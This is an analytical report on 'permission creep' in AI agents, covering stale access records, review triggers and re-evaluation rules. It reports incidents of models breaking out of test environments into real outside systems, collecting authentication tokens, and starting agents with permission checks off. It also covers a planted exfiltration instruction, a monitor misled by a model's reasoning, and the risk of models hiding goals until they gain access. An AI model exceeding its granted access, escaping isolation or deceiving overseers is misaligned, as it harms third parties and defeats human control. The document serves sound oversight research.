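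Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. Their closest parallel to permission creep is MCAS, the flight-control software behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing first designed it to act only in rare situations, then gave it more control over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor. Each change passed its own assessment. Reviewing every change is therefore no protection if each review considers only the latest one. Barkett and colleagues chose disasters that had been investigated unusually thoroughly, so their cases show how this drift works but not how often it leads to disaster.

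### Six grants and no review

The point values in this example are invented. A rule sets the access threshold at 10 points, and an agent has a reviewed baseline of 4. A single change needs a new review only if it adds 2 points or more. Over several months, the agent receives six grants.

| Grant | Points added | Total access | New review required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed baseline | – | 4 | – |
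| 1. Read internal documents | 1 | 5 | No |
| 2. Create test branches | 1 | 6 | No |
| 3. Run automated builds | 1 | 7 | No |
| 4. Merge code | 1.5 | 8.5 | No |
| 5. Launch training jobs | 1.5 | 10 (threshold reached) | No |
| 6. Read evaluation results | 1.5 | 11.5 | No |

The agent reaches the access threshold at the fifth grant and ends at 11.5, nearly three times its baseline. Each grant adds less than 2 points, so nobody reviews any of them. If the model is also above the capability threshold, the developer has been required to provide an alignment argument since the fifth grant, but its files still list the agent's score as 4.

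Changing the review limit doesn't solve this. The gap between the baseline and the threshold is 6 points. If changes of less than *s* points don't need review, a developer can close the gap without review by making more than 6/*s* changes. With a limit of 2 points, four changes are enough. Halving the limit to 1 point raises the minimum to seven, but it would also require a review of all six grants in the example, including permission to read internal documents.

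A limit of 1.5 points looks better because it would trigger a review of the right to merge code before the agent reaches the threshold. But the limit helps only if the reviewer considers the agent's total access. A reviewer who considers only what merging adds to the agent's present access will find 1.5 points and may approve it, then approve the next two grants in the same way. A rule that measured growth from the reviewed baseline would require a review at the second grant.

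Adding up points also misses the risk that comes from combining permissions. An agent that can merge code into the training software still depends on someone else to start a training run. Once it can also launch training jobs, it can change how a model is trained and then train it. Permission to read evaluation results might be the least risky of the six on its own, but it would show this agent whether the company's tests had detected the change. That permission adds much more risk as the sixth grant than it would have as the first, so a fixed value of 1.5 is too low for it here. Microsoft makes the same point about office agents, whose access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk in each case, but who can combine what they find across all four.

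### When the two conditions are checked at different times

A rule with one condition goes out of date only when its one measurement does. A trigger that combines capability with access depends on both measurements, so it can give the wrong answer if either is out of date, even if both were accurate when they were made.

Suppose the model behind the agent in the example was already above the capability threshold at the last assessment. The assessors recorded a capable model with 4 points of access and correctly concluded that the rule required nothing of the developer. The agent's access then rises to 11.5 points, but the model stays the same, so the team that tests capabilities has no reason to test it again. The people who grant access each see one request and may not know that the model already meets the capability condition. Under a rule based on capability alone, the developer would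 have had to make its argument at the start.

Regular checks may not help if each team updates only its own figure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the capability threshold is 8. In January, assessors record a capability of 6 and access of 4. In March, the developer moves the agent to a stronger model. The testing team measures a capability of 9, above the threshold, but uses January's access figure of 4 and concludes that the trigger isn't met. In June, the security team counts all the agent's permissions and gets 11.5, but uses January's capability figure of 6 and reaches the same conclusion. Both teams measured correctly, but neither checked the trigger using the current figures of 9 for capability and 11.5 for access.

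An assessment can also become outdated even when the measures of capability and access have not changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's authority may become inappropriate because a security control fails or because its environment no longer resembles the one in which it was evaluated. For instance, if a code reviewer becomes less careful, the agent has more freedom even though its permissions are the same.

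### Permissions inherited from an earlier model

In the reverse case, a model has all six grants but is well below the capability threshold, so the trigger places no obligations on the developer, even if the model's access is counted accurately. The developer then replaces it with a model above the threshold. Microsoft notes that most organisations keep an agent's identity stable over time, which makes the agent easier to manage, so the new model can take over the old account with all its permissions.

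When a new model replaces the old one, the agent's access doesn't change. A rule that covers only changes in access therefore doesn't trigger a review, even though the agent now meets both the capability and access conditions. The new model can merge code and launch training jobs without anyone having decided that it should. People granted those rights to its predecessor, perhaps because it couldn't have done much harm with them. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) treats when an existing grant remains valid after the agent has changed as a separate question. Existing policies on tools limit what an agent may do but don't answer that question.

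Carlucci and colleagues call the sudden change a model swap discontinuity. The developer has tuned its monitoring to the old model's behaviour, so a gap can suddenly appear between the agent's abilities and its safeguards. They think this could happen if staff get a new model before the company has finished testing it or updated its monitors.

The frameworks described earlier suit this case better than slow growth in access, because most of them tie their duties to new or more capable models. Assessors still need to know what access the new model will have on its first day. If they copy the figure from the last assessment, they repeat the testing team's mistake.

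### Pressure to widen access inside AI companies

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to keep widening their models' access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), another report from Apollo Research, points out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable staff a frontier developer has. A model that can do their work may therefore be worth more to the company when used internally than when sold. But it can't do that work from an isolated machine, because it needs computing power to run experiments, tools to analyse the results, and the ability to change code. A company that restricts the model's access therefore gives up part of the benefit.

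Competition gives a developer more to lose from restrictions. A developer that automates its research gets better models sooner and can use them to speed up its research again, so the company in front may pull further ahead. Stix and colleagues describe this as a "winner takes all" dynamic. A manager who expects this dynamic will find it hard to withhold a permission that rivals are probably granting.

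Developers also have less incentive to invest in safety when only their own staff use a model, because concerns about reputation and customers are weaker than before a public release. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff may want weaker ones. And if agents write code faster than engineers can read it, human approval becomes the slowest step and an obvious one to relax.

One scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* follows an AI system with the broad task of improving AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, and its impressed developers give it harder problems, more resources and more autonomy. The system later begins to work around its overseers, but at first its useful work is enough to earn it more access without deception.

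Faster research would also make each assessment go out of date sooner. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a rough calculation. They assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so a developer can train a model to the same performance with a third of the computing power. If AI researchers raised this to a factor of nine a year, a normal year's progress would take half a year, because the square root of nine is three. They expect developers to replace their research models whenever better ones become available, which may leave too little time for checks between one model and the next. At each replacement, a stronger model could inherit old permissions.

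Much of this was conjecture when the report came out in April 2025, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that companies had published very little about internal use. Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources suggests that their concern was realistic, though one instance doesn't show what caused it. Developers also have a reason to limit access, since they would suffer directly if an agent corrupted their training code or leaked their model. But such losses are rare and uncertain, while the benefits of wider access arrive every day. In their later report on loss of control, Stix and colleagues expect economic gain to outweigh caution even at companies that are careful with permissions at first. They add that a system's risk profile changes whenever its access does, so confidence in the original arrangement doesn't extend to later ones.

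Carlucci and colleagues explain how pressure of this kind could weaken several safeguards at once. They use a method from industrial safety that looks for accidents arising from normal variation in everyday work, without any single part failing. A company's policies shape how developers use an agent, what the agent may do, how its code gets approved and how closely anyone monitors it. Over months, exceptions to permissions accumulate. The company removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keeps its review requirements the same as the volume of code grows. Each adjustment makes sense on its own, but the same pressures drive them all, and each reduces the margin of safety. A mistake that one safeguard misses is then more likely to get past the others.

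The remaining checks may be less independent than they look. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that examines an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may arrive after the code has been merged. Reviewers see the agent's explanation together with its code, and may confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code themselves. As agents write more of the tests and documentation, their habits also become part of the standard for judging later work. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and haven't confirmed that any of this happens at a particular company. Their analysis also assumes nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately exploits them.

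### Staged widening as sound practice

Companies have good reason to let an agent's access grow in steps. A company that never widens the access gets little use from the agent, and one that tries to settle everything at the start has to guess. Small steps let the company find mistakes while they are easy to fix, and employers give new engineers more responsibility over time in much the same way. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in 2026, accepts standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and reserves permissions that adapt to risk for high-stakes work. On this view, a sensible team could have made the six grants in the example, since the agent read documents before it created test branches and worked in test branches before it merged anything.

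Some proposals set out how to expand an agent's permissions deliberately. *Soei* (2026) defines five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code that a person applies to merging and deploying code within a policy. An agent must meet a set standard of evidence to reach each level, and drops back automatically if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires a person to authorise every increase in an agent's autonomy at a particular skill and, after the first step, also requires evidence that the agent is competent at that skill. If quality falls, the system withdraws that autonomy automatically. This makes access harder to gain than to lose, the opposite of what happens in permission creep.

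Staged widening can involve steps just as small as those in creep, but someone decides in advance what the agent must show before it gets the next permission, checks that it has done so, and can withdraw the permission later. With creep, the main evidence for granting a new permission is that nothing has gone wrong under the existing ones. If an agent has produced good code in test branches for three months, that shows it can write good code, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agent would do if nobody had to approve its code.

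A good record is also weak evidence that a model is aligned. Careless errors tend to show up over time, but a model covertly pursuing its own goals would have reason to behave well until it had enough access to act on them. Its record could look just like a trustworthy model's. A developer can reasonably rely on past performance to decide whether an agent is competent to merge code, but it needs other evidence, such as tests for deception, to decide whether letting it do so would be safe.

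Staged schemes can also miss the total. Because *The Digital Apprentice* treats each skill separately, an agent could earn the rights to merge code, launch training jobs and read evaluation results with good evidence each time, and reach 11.5 points without anyone assessing the three together. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* partly addresses this with a fixed ceiling set by the user. An agent can gain authority below the ceiling by meeting specified conditions, but it cannot raise the ceiling with evidence it produces. In the example, a ceiling just below 10 points would block the fifth grant until someone had done a full assessment. The ceiling would have to be set for a particular model, however, because access that is safe for a weak model may be far too much for its successor.

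## Evidence that access grows and that records of it go wrong

The clearest evidence that a developer has widened its own agents' access comes from Anthropic. In *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, the company wrote that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. By May, that level of access had become routine. Anthropic thinks that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as capabilities and access expand.

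This is good evidence that access grew, because Anthropic was comparing its own systems at two dates and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much its agents could break. It is weaker evidence of permission creep, because Anthropic may have reviewed the change as a whole before allowing it. The company didn't say how many agents have this access or which separate grants led to it, so an outsider can't tell how far the agents' access has moved from its last reviewed baseline.

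### Anthropic's figures on its internal agents

Most of Anthropic's published figures describe how much work its agents do, which is easier to measure than access. In a 2025 survey, 132 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. The company recruited them through internal channels and direct outreach, so keen users may have been more likely to answer. The same study found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was taking about 20 actions in a row, up from about 10. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

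These figures matter for reliance, which is one of the conditions in Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, but they don't measure access. An agent that writes 80% of a company's code can have the same permissions as when it wrote 2%, if a person still approves every merge. Longer runs of actions may only mean that a better model gets stuck less often. The Next Web also reports that a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still review one another's code, each has about eight times as much to read, so their approval is probably a weaker check than it was.

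Anthropic's risk reports deal with internal use more directly, but they don't form a series for tracing access over time. Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot report on one model, Claude Opus 4, using evidence up to August 2025. In February 2026 it produced the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and its first periodic Risk Report, which covers the company's systems as a whole. The update on Claude Mythos Preview followed in April and the next Risk Report in August. Three of the five documents cover a single model and two cover the whole company, so differences between them may only reflect the change of subject.

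Anthropic's publications also give little detail. The April update covers deployment and usage patterns in less than a page. Anthropic redacted parts of the pilot report and the *Sabotage Risk Report*, partly to avoid helping people misuse its models and partly to protect commercially sensitive information. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic gave it some internal monitoring results for the February Risk Report that were not published. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company wrote in August only that Claude produced a "large majority" of its merged production code, although it had already published a figure of more than 80%. Anthropic attributed the higher risk rating in the August report to incidents during cybersecurity tests, so the rating does not show that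 internal agents had gained permissions.

There is even less evidence about other developers. METR's assessment of agents inside four companies covered only February and March 2026, and one observation per company can't show a trend.

### Autonomy among Claude Code's users

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, though they also interrupt it more often while it works. Anthropic describes this increase in autonomy as gradual and as a sign of growing trust. But it acknowledges that some users may simply be changing a setting that never suited them, since Claude Code requires approval for every action by default.

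The comparison between new and experienced users is also weak because people who dislike handing over control may stop using the product. Their departure would make the experienced group look more trusting even if no individual had changed. A better test would follow the same people over time. Anthropic's study also concludes that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. If so, autonomy could keep growing for some time even without better models.

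In August 2026, Anthropic widened autonomy for many customers by making *auto mode* the default on four of its plans. In this mode, an automated reviewer decides whether the agent's actions may go ahead, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users were approving 97% of permission prompts, and that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. In May, it had reported that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions. The change may therefore have increased autonomy without increasing risk. But anyone tracking access by counting the permissions that users granted would have missed the change, because users didn't grant anything.

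These customers are a reasonable guide to how engineers at an AI company might behave, since those engineers use the same tool and face the same stream of prompts. However, a developer who stops checking an agent's work on training code takes a much larger risk than a customer who stops checking its work on a website. Anthropic's later usage data cover about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but Anthropic collected them to study how people use the tool, and heavier use doesn't necessarily mean wider access.

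### Permissions that remain after their last use

Access also accumulates when nobody revokes permissions that an agent no longer needs. Yu and colleagues designed CreepScope to count these permissions. They wrote 12 workflows for storage, communication and cloud operations, each with four to seven steps that each need one new permission. They replayed the workflows under four ways of granting permissions. At each step, they counted one unit for every permission that the agent held but didn't need for that step.

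Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and then sends a message. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and keeps them all, it has no unneeded permissions at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, for a total of three units. If it receives all three at the start, it has two unneeded permissions at every step, for a total of six units. Three of those six come from permissions it has finished with, and three from permissions it doesn't need yet.

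The table gives the averages for the 12 workflows.

| How the agent gets permissions | All unneeded permissions (units) | Permissions kept after their last use (units) | Permissions left when the task ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available, from the start | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each permission when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
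| Each permission for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting an agent to what its task needs removes most of the excess, but only withdrawing permissions reduces the 13 units that come from keeping them too long.

The figure of 13 follows from how Yu and colleagues built the workflows. In a workflow of *n* steps, an agent that never loses a permission accumulates 0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1) units of leftover permissions, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For four, five, six and seven steps, this gives 6, 10, 15 and 21, which average 13. The result would be the same for any agent, so it isn't evidence about how agents behave. But leftover permissions add up quickly, since the same formula gives 190 units for a workflow of 20 steps.

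Yu and colleagues also tested a small open model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated email task. In 12 of the 24 runs, they planted an instruction to send a second message to an outside address after the approved one. The model tried to follow it every time. It succeeded in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. It completed its proper task in all 24 runs.

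In this test, withdrawing a permission prevented a harmful action without interfering with the work. But the test used one task and one planted instruction, and the repeated runs all gave the same result, so it can't show how often leftover permissions cause harm. The expiring permissions also depended on the researchers knowing exactly what each step required, which a developer whose agent is looking for an unfamiliar bug doesn't know in advance. Yu and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of what can happen, and it doesn't measure any company's agents.

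Some systems don't let users withdraw permissions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users decide what an agent may do, nearly all of them from research papers. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other systems learn rules from a user's decisions but don't let the user undo them.

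Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These products generally did better than the research systems at letting users change their minds. But once a user had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without it, so someone who checked only a new session would conclude that the permission was gone. Old sessions, though, stayed in the app's history and still had access when the user reopened them.

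The researchers could study these products only from the outside, and companies update them often, so the gap may no longer exist. A developer's engineers can usually cancel an internal credential at its source, which a customer may be unable to do. The study therefore shows that permissions can be hard to withdraw in widely used products, but not that the same is true of a developer's internal systems.

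Researchers who study long-running agents have paid much more attention to what agents remember than to what they are allowed to do. Of the 435 works coded for *Always-On Agents*, 269 deal with retrieving stored information. Only 72 deal with authority, which here means whatever permits a stored item to influence an action, and 27 include any way to roll back decisions that depended on such items. Work on authority and rollback may be even rarer in the field as a whole, because many of the searches targeted work on governance. The exact counts are uncertain, since agreement with a second coder was 0.74 on the set of labels that includes authority. The counts also cover only research papers, so a company could have good controls that it has never published. Interest is growing, with the share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rising from 12% for 2023 to 46% for 2026.

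### Surveys of businesses that use agents

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of 1,100 surveyed IT and security decision-makers said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. This is useful evidence of change over time, but it relies on respondents' memory, and a company that stopped reviewing one trivial action counts the same as one that handed its production systems over to AI.

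Zorz does not say who paid for the survey. His commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, a security company that sells tools for limiting which systems can connect to one another. Illumio benefits if customers worry about what their agents can reach.

The same survey suggests that many organisations know only part of what their agents do. While 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI uses their data and systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. In another survey, Cequence reports that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least access necessary. The rest relied on broad standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. A research firm surveyed 202 leaders on Cequence's behalf, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure;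 the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). Cequence sells protection for AI agents, so it had an interest in the result.

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 8% of respondents said that their agents never exceed their intended permissions. Some of the other 92% may not have known whether their agents did, rather than having seen it happen. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner who was responsible for them.

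The surveys provide less information about harm. Three in four organisations in Zorz's article had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, a category that includes both real damage and near misses. About a quarter had an agent that connected to a system without approval, and similar shares had one that accessed data it shouldn't have seen or took an unapproved action. These figures don't distinguish agents whose access had grown from agents that had too much access from the start, so they can't show that growth caused the incidents.

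### Access that nobody had recorded

The best-documented errors in the record of an agent's access come from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests the model's ability to attack computer systems by having it retrieve hidden information from a target machine. An outside partner, Irregular, built the environments for the tests mentioned earlier, in which models were told in their prompts that they had no internet connection but used one to break into outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew that the connection was open.

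The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April 2026, and Anthropic found it on July 24, about three months later. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It found all three within a day of starting its search. The evidence was already in Anthropic's transcripts, but nobody had compared what the models were doing with what they were supposed to be able to reach. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

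A fourth incident, from January 2026, took even longer to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic identified them in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering material for METR. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had pressed the company on whether it could affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other cases of similar or worse severity. That result is reassuring about serious harm, but it doesn't show how many tests gave a model internet access by mistake.

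Routine monitoring had little chance of catching the error. The first three incidents took place where Anthropic sampled 0.2% of activity, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If the company sampled individual runs at that rate, its chance of picking at least one of the six runs involved was about 1%.

A wrong description of access can also mislead a monitor that examines the right run. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has finished. They would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The false statement in the prompt had in effect carried over into the model's reasoning, which described its surroundings as simulated and led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

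The error mattered especially because Anthropic had run the models without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks to measure their full abilities, on the assumption that the tests were isolated. Developers follow the same logic when they use a conjunctive trigger to exempt a capable model whose access is low. If the access figure is wrong, they have left out protections they would otherwise have considered necessary.

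These incidents show that a developer can be wrong about a model's access for months. They aren't evidence that access grows, since nobody widened it step by step. The harm came from the models' behaviour as well as the open connection. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When it recreated the situation involving Mythos 5, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. All three had the same simulated access, so the difference came from their behaviour.

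The damage also varied. Anthropic reported that in the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued.

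Accurate records don't guarantee safety, either. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. OpenAI's test environment was isolated at first, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. The record was correct when the test began, and the escape made it wrong.

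Records can also go wrong in ordinary products. Claude Cowork had a list of approved internet destinations that included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could trick the agent into sending a user's files to someone else's account on that service. Anthropic had thought of the list as places the agent could contact, but approving a destination also allowed everything the agent could do there. The company has since fixed the problem.

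A setting can mislead as much as a list. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for a connected email tool, but Claude still created a draft without asking them. An automated reviewer had apparently approved it. A draft is harmless, but an auditor who relied on the setting would have wrongly concluded that a person approved every action. The auditor could then underestimate the agent's access when applying a conjunctive trigger.

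An agent may also acquire access that nobody gave it. Anthropic reported "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 during internal pilot use, in a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. These tokens work like temporary passwords, so an agent that collects them may get into systems that its own permissions don't cover. A complete list of the permissions people granted it would then understate its access. The passage doesn't establish how often this happened or whether it caused any damage.

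In the case most relevant to a developer's own agents, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on one of the company's computing clusters, which held very sensitive resources, according to rud.is. Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's use of AI, and its automated after-the-fact monitoring didn't cover it. Instructions left over from earlier work caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic noticed only when one of them deleted jobs on the cluster.

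This resembles permission creep more closely than the cybersecurity tests do, because an old instruction gave new agents freedom that nobody had reconsidered. The only known harm was the deleted jobs, but agents that acted less conspicuously might have gone unnoticed for much longer. By August 31, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

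## Rules for re-examining a system when its permissions expand

If access grows through small grants and the records of it go out of date, a developer needs a re-evaluation rule that names the changes or dates requiring a new risk assessment. To work against permission creep, the rule must also specify who decides whether a review is due and what the reviewer compares the system with. Medical-device regulators have had to settle all of these points, but most proposals for AI settle only some of them.

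### Auditing every proposal to expand access

The strictest rule comes from Sharkey and colleagues, who want an audit of every proposed change to an AI system's affordances. These include new tools and interfaces, wider distribution to users, training on live interactions, and changes to guardrails. One guardrail they mention is a rule that the system must ask a person before it runs code or uses the internet. Removing such a rule expands the system's affordances in their sense, so letting an agent merge code without approval would require an audit even if the agent got no new tool.

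The audit consists of a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests of the system. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish deployment audits, which check for excessive access that a developer grants on purpose, from security audits, which check for access that a system gets by accident. The open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was an accident, so a rule triggered only by proposals to expand access would have missed it.

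Sharkey and colleagues leave open who should carry out the audits, but they want both internal and external auditors to have that power, partly to keep the auditors' incentives in line with the public interest. They would give a publicly accountable institution the final say over training experiments that involve very capable systems or large affordances.

In the six-grant example, this rule requires six audits, including one for permission to read internal documents. It should rarely miss a grant that staff recognise as a change. But a company with hundreds of agents could need thousands of audits a year, and auditors who are short of time may judge each request separately. An auditor who sees only that the fifth grant adds 1.5 points might approve it without noticing that it brings the agent to the threshold. Sharkey and colleagues deliberately put safety ahead of cost and political viability,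 so they don't try to show that companies could afford all these audits.

### Fixed dates and changes in risk

Stix and colleagues suggest reassessing an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions at set intervals and whenever its risk profile changes. Going by the rest of their framework, the reviewer would check whether the task needs each affordance and list every action it could make possible. The reviewer would also check that each permission is the minimum the task requires, weigh its benefits against the loss of human oversight, and consider whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Because this review covers all the agent's affordances and permissions, it can catch an accumulation that a series of separate audits would miss.

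Stix and colleagues don't specify who should do the reviews or how often, and the interval matters a lot. Suppose the agent in the example receives one grant a month. With reviews every three months, it would have 7 points at the first review and 11.5 at the second, one month after it reached the threshold. With reviews every four months, it would have 8.5 points at the first review and wouldn't be reviewed again until the eighth month, three months after it reached the threshold.

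Reviews on fixed dates don't depend on anyone noticing a change in risk. Reviewing a system whenever its risk profile changes sounds faster, but somebody has to assess the risk to discover that it has changed. Anthropic's 30-day rule has the same problem, because the 30 days run from the company's own determination. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as potentially "a creeping problem", in which it may be hard to identify the moment when people lost control. If there is no such moment, a review that has to be triggered by an event may never start.

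### Separate triggers for capability, behaviour and components

Another proposal attaches a different duty to each type of change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) study commercial models that customers use through an API, which lets software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. The provider can revise the model's instructions, replace a safety filter or add tools without changing the model's public name. Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed update silent if it materially affects what users experience.

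To find out how well outsiders can follow such changes, they scored nine model providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18, while Meta came last with 8. Eight of the nine kept a public changelog, but only two used it to flag changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek kept the same model name for 19 months while the system behind it went through ten documented releases.

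Seven providers published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one evaluated. This seems to be a choice rather than a technical limit, since Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents. An evaluator can use that code to check later that nothing has changed.

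The scores measure what providers disclose, so a provider with a low score may still have careful internal reviews. One person did the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence. None of the questions concerns tool access or permissions, so the scorecard is only indirect evidence about access. But customers who can't tell which version of a model they are using will probably also struggle to tell when it has gained a new tool.

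Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

- *Capability.* If a change shifts benchmark results beyond a set threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses to do, or introduces a dangerous capability that it lacked, the provider must evaluate it fully again.
- *Drift.* If the model's responses to a large set of prompts move beyond a set threshold, the provider must update its documentation.
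- *Components.* If the provider modifies a listed part of the system, such as its instructions, safety filters or tool access, it must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would therefore catch new tool access, but it would only require disclosure. A full evaluation would follow only if the capability trigger also applied, and new access needn't change any test score. An agent newly able to alter training code would have gained a dangerous capability if the term included contextual capabilities, meaning what the agent can do with its present access. But the trigger's other conditions rely on tests of the model, which suggests that a provider would look for new skills rather than new access.

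Some new permissions may not count as tool access. For example, letting a coding agent merge without approval changes only what it may do with a tool it already has for working in the company's repository. The proposal also applies most directly to hosted APIs, so it may not cover agents that a developer uses only internally. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds as illustrations, and acknowledge that providers might optimise for the chosen tests while their models drift in other ways.

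A dated log of changes in tool access would be useful because a later reviewer could add up the changes. A separate rule would have to set how much growth in access requires a review.

### Cumulative comparison with the reviewed baseline

Under a cumulative rule, the reviewer compares the access an agent would have after a proposed grant with its reviewed baseline, rather than with the access it had the day before. In the six-grant example, the baseline is 4 points and the limit is 2 points above it. The second grant would bring the total to 6, so it requires a review.

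Later grants need fewer reviews if each completed review sets a new baseline. If the baseline stays at 4, every further grant needs a review, because the total never drops below 6 again.

| Grant | Total access | Baseline in force | Growth since baseline | Review required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read internal documents | 5 | 4 | 1 | No |
| 2. Create test branches | 6 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 3. Run automated builds | 7 | 6 | 1 | No |
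| 4. Merge code | 8.5 | 6 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 5. Launch training jobs | 10 (threshold reached) | 8.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 6. Read evaluation results | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3 | Yes |

With a moving baseline, the agent reaches the access threshold at the fifth grant without a review. The rule catches the growth one grant later, when the agent can already launch training jobs. The developer can close this gap by adding a condition. Let A′ be the total access after the proposed grant, A₀ the current baseline, *s* the limit on growth and a* the access threshold. Then:

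**A review is due if A′ − A₀ ≥ s or A′ ≥ a\*.**

This requires reviews at the second, fourth, fifth and sixth grants, two fewer than auditing every proposal would require. The developer also needs a review when it replaces the model, because a more capable model can inherit all six permissions without changing A′.

For this to work, somebody has to keep the running total and have the authority to stop a grant. Carlucci and colleagues could not identify anyone with comparable responsibility in developers' public documents. The total also has to be right. If the log omits a permission that the agent borrows from a user's account, the comparison will be wrong even if the reviewer is careful.

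Points also miss dangerous combinations of permissions, so a developer may want to list some of those separately. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes a proposal never to let one agent read private data, receive untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, because an attacker is much more likely to steal the data through an agent that can do all three. For the coding agent, a developer could require a full review before any agent can merge code, launch training jobs and read evaluation results. The sixth grant would then trigger a full review even if the developer had given it a score of zero.

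### How US medical-device law treats successive changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses cumulative comparison for medical devices. Before selling many types of device, a manufacturer must submit a 510(k) notification to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device for sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) when it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use.

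FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains how to assess a series of small changes to a medical device. Each time the manufacturer changes the device, it compares the result with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k). It can make several changes without a new submission, but should submit one when their cumulative effect reaches the regulatory threshold. If it makes several changes at once, it assesses them separately and together.

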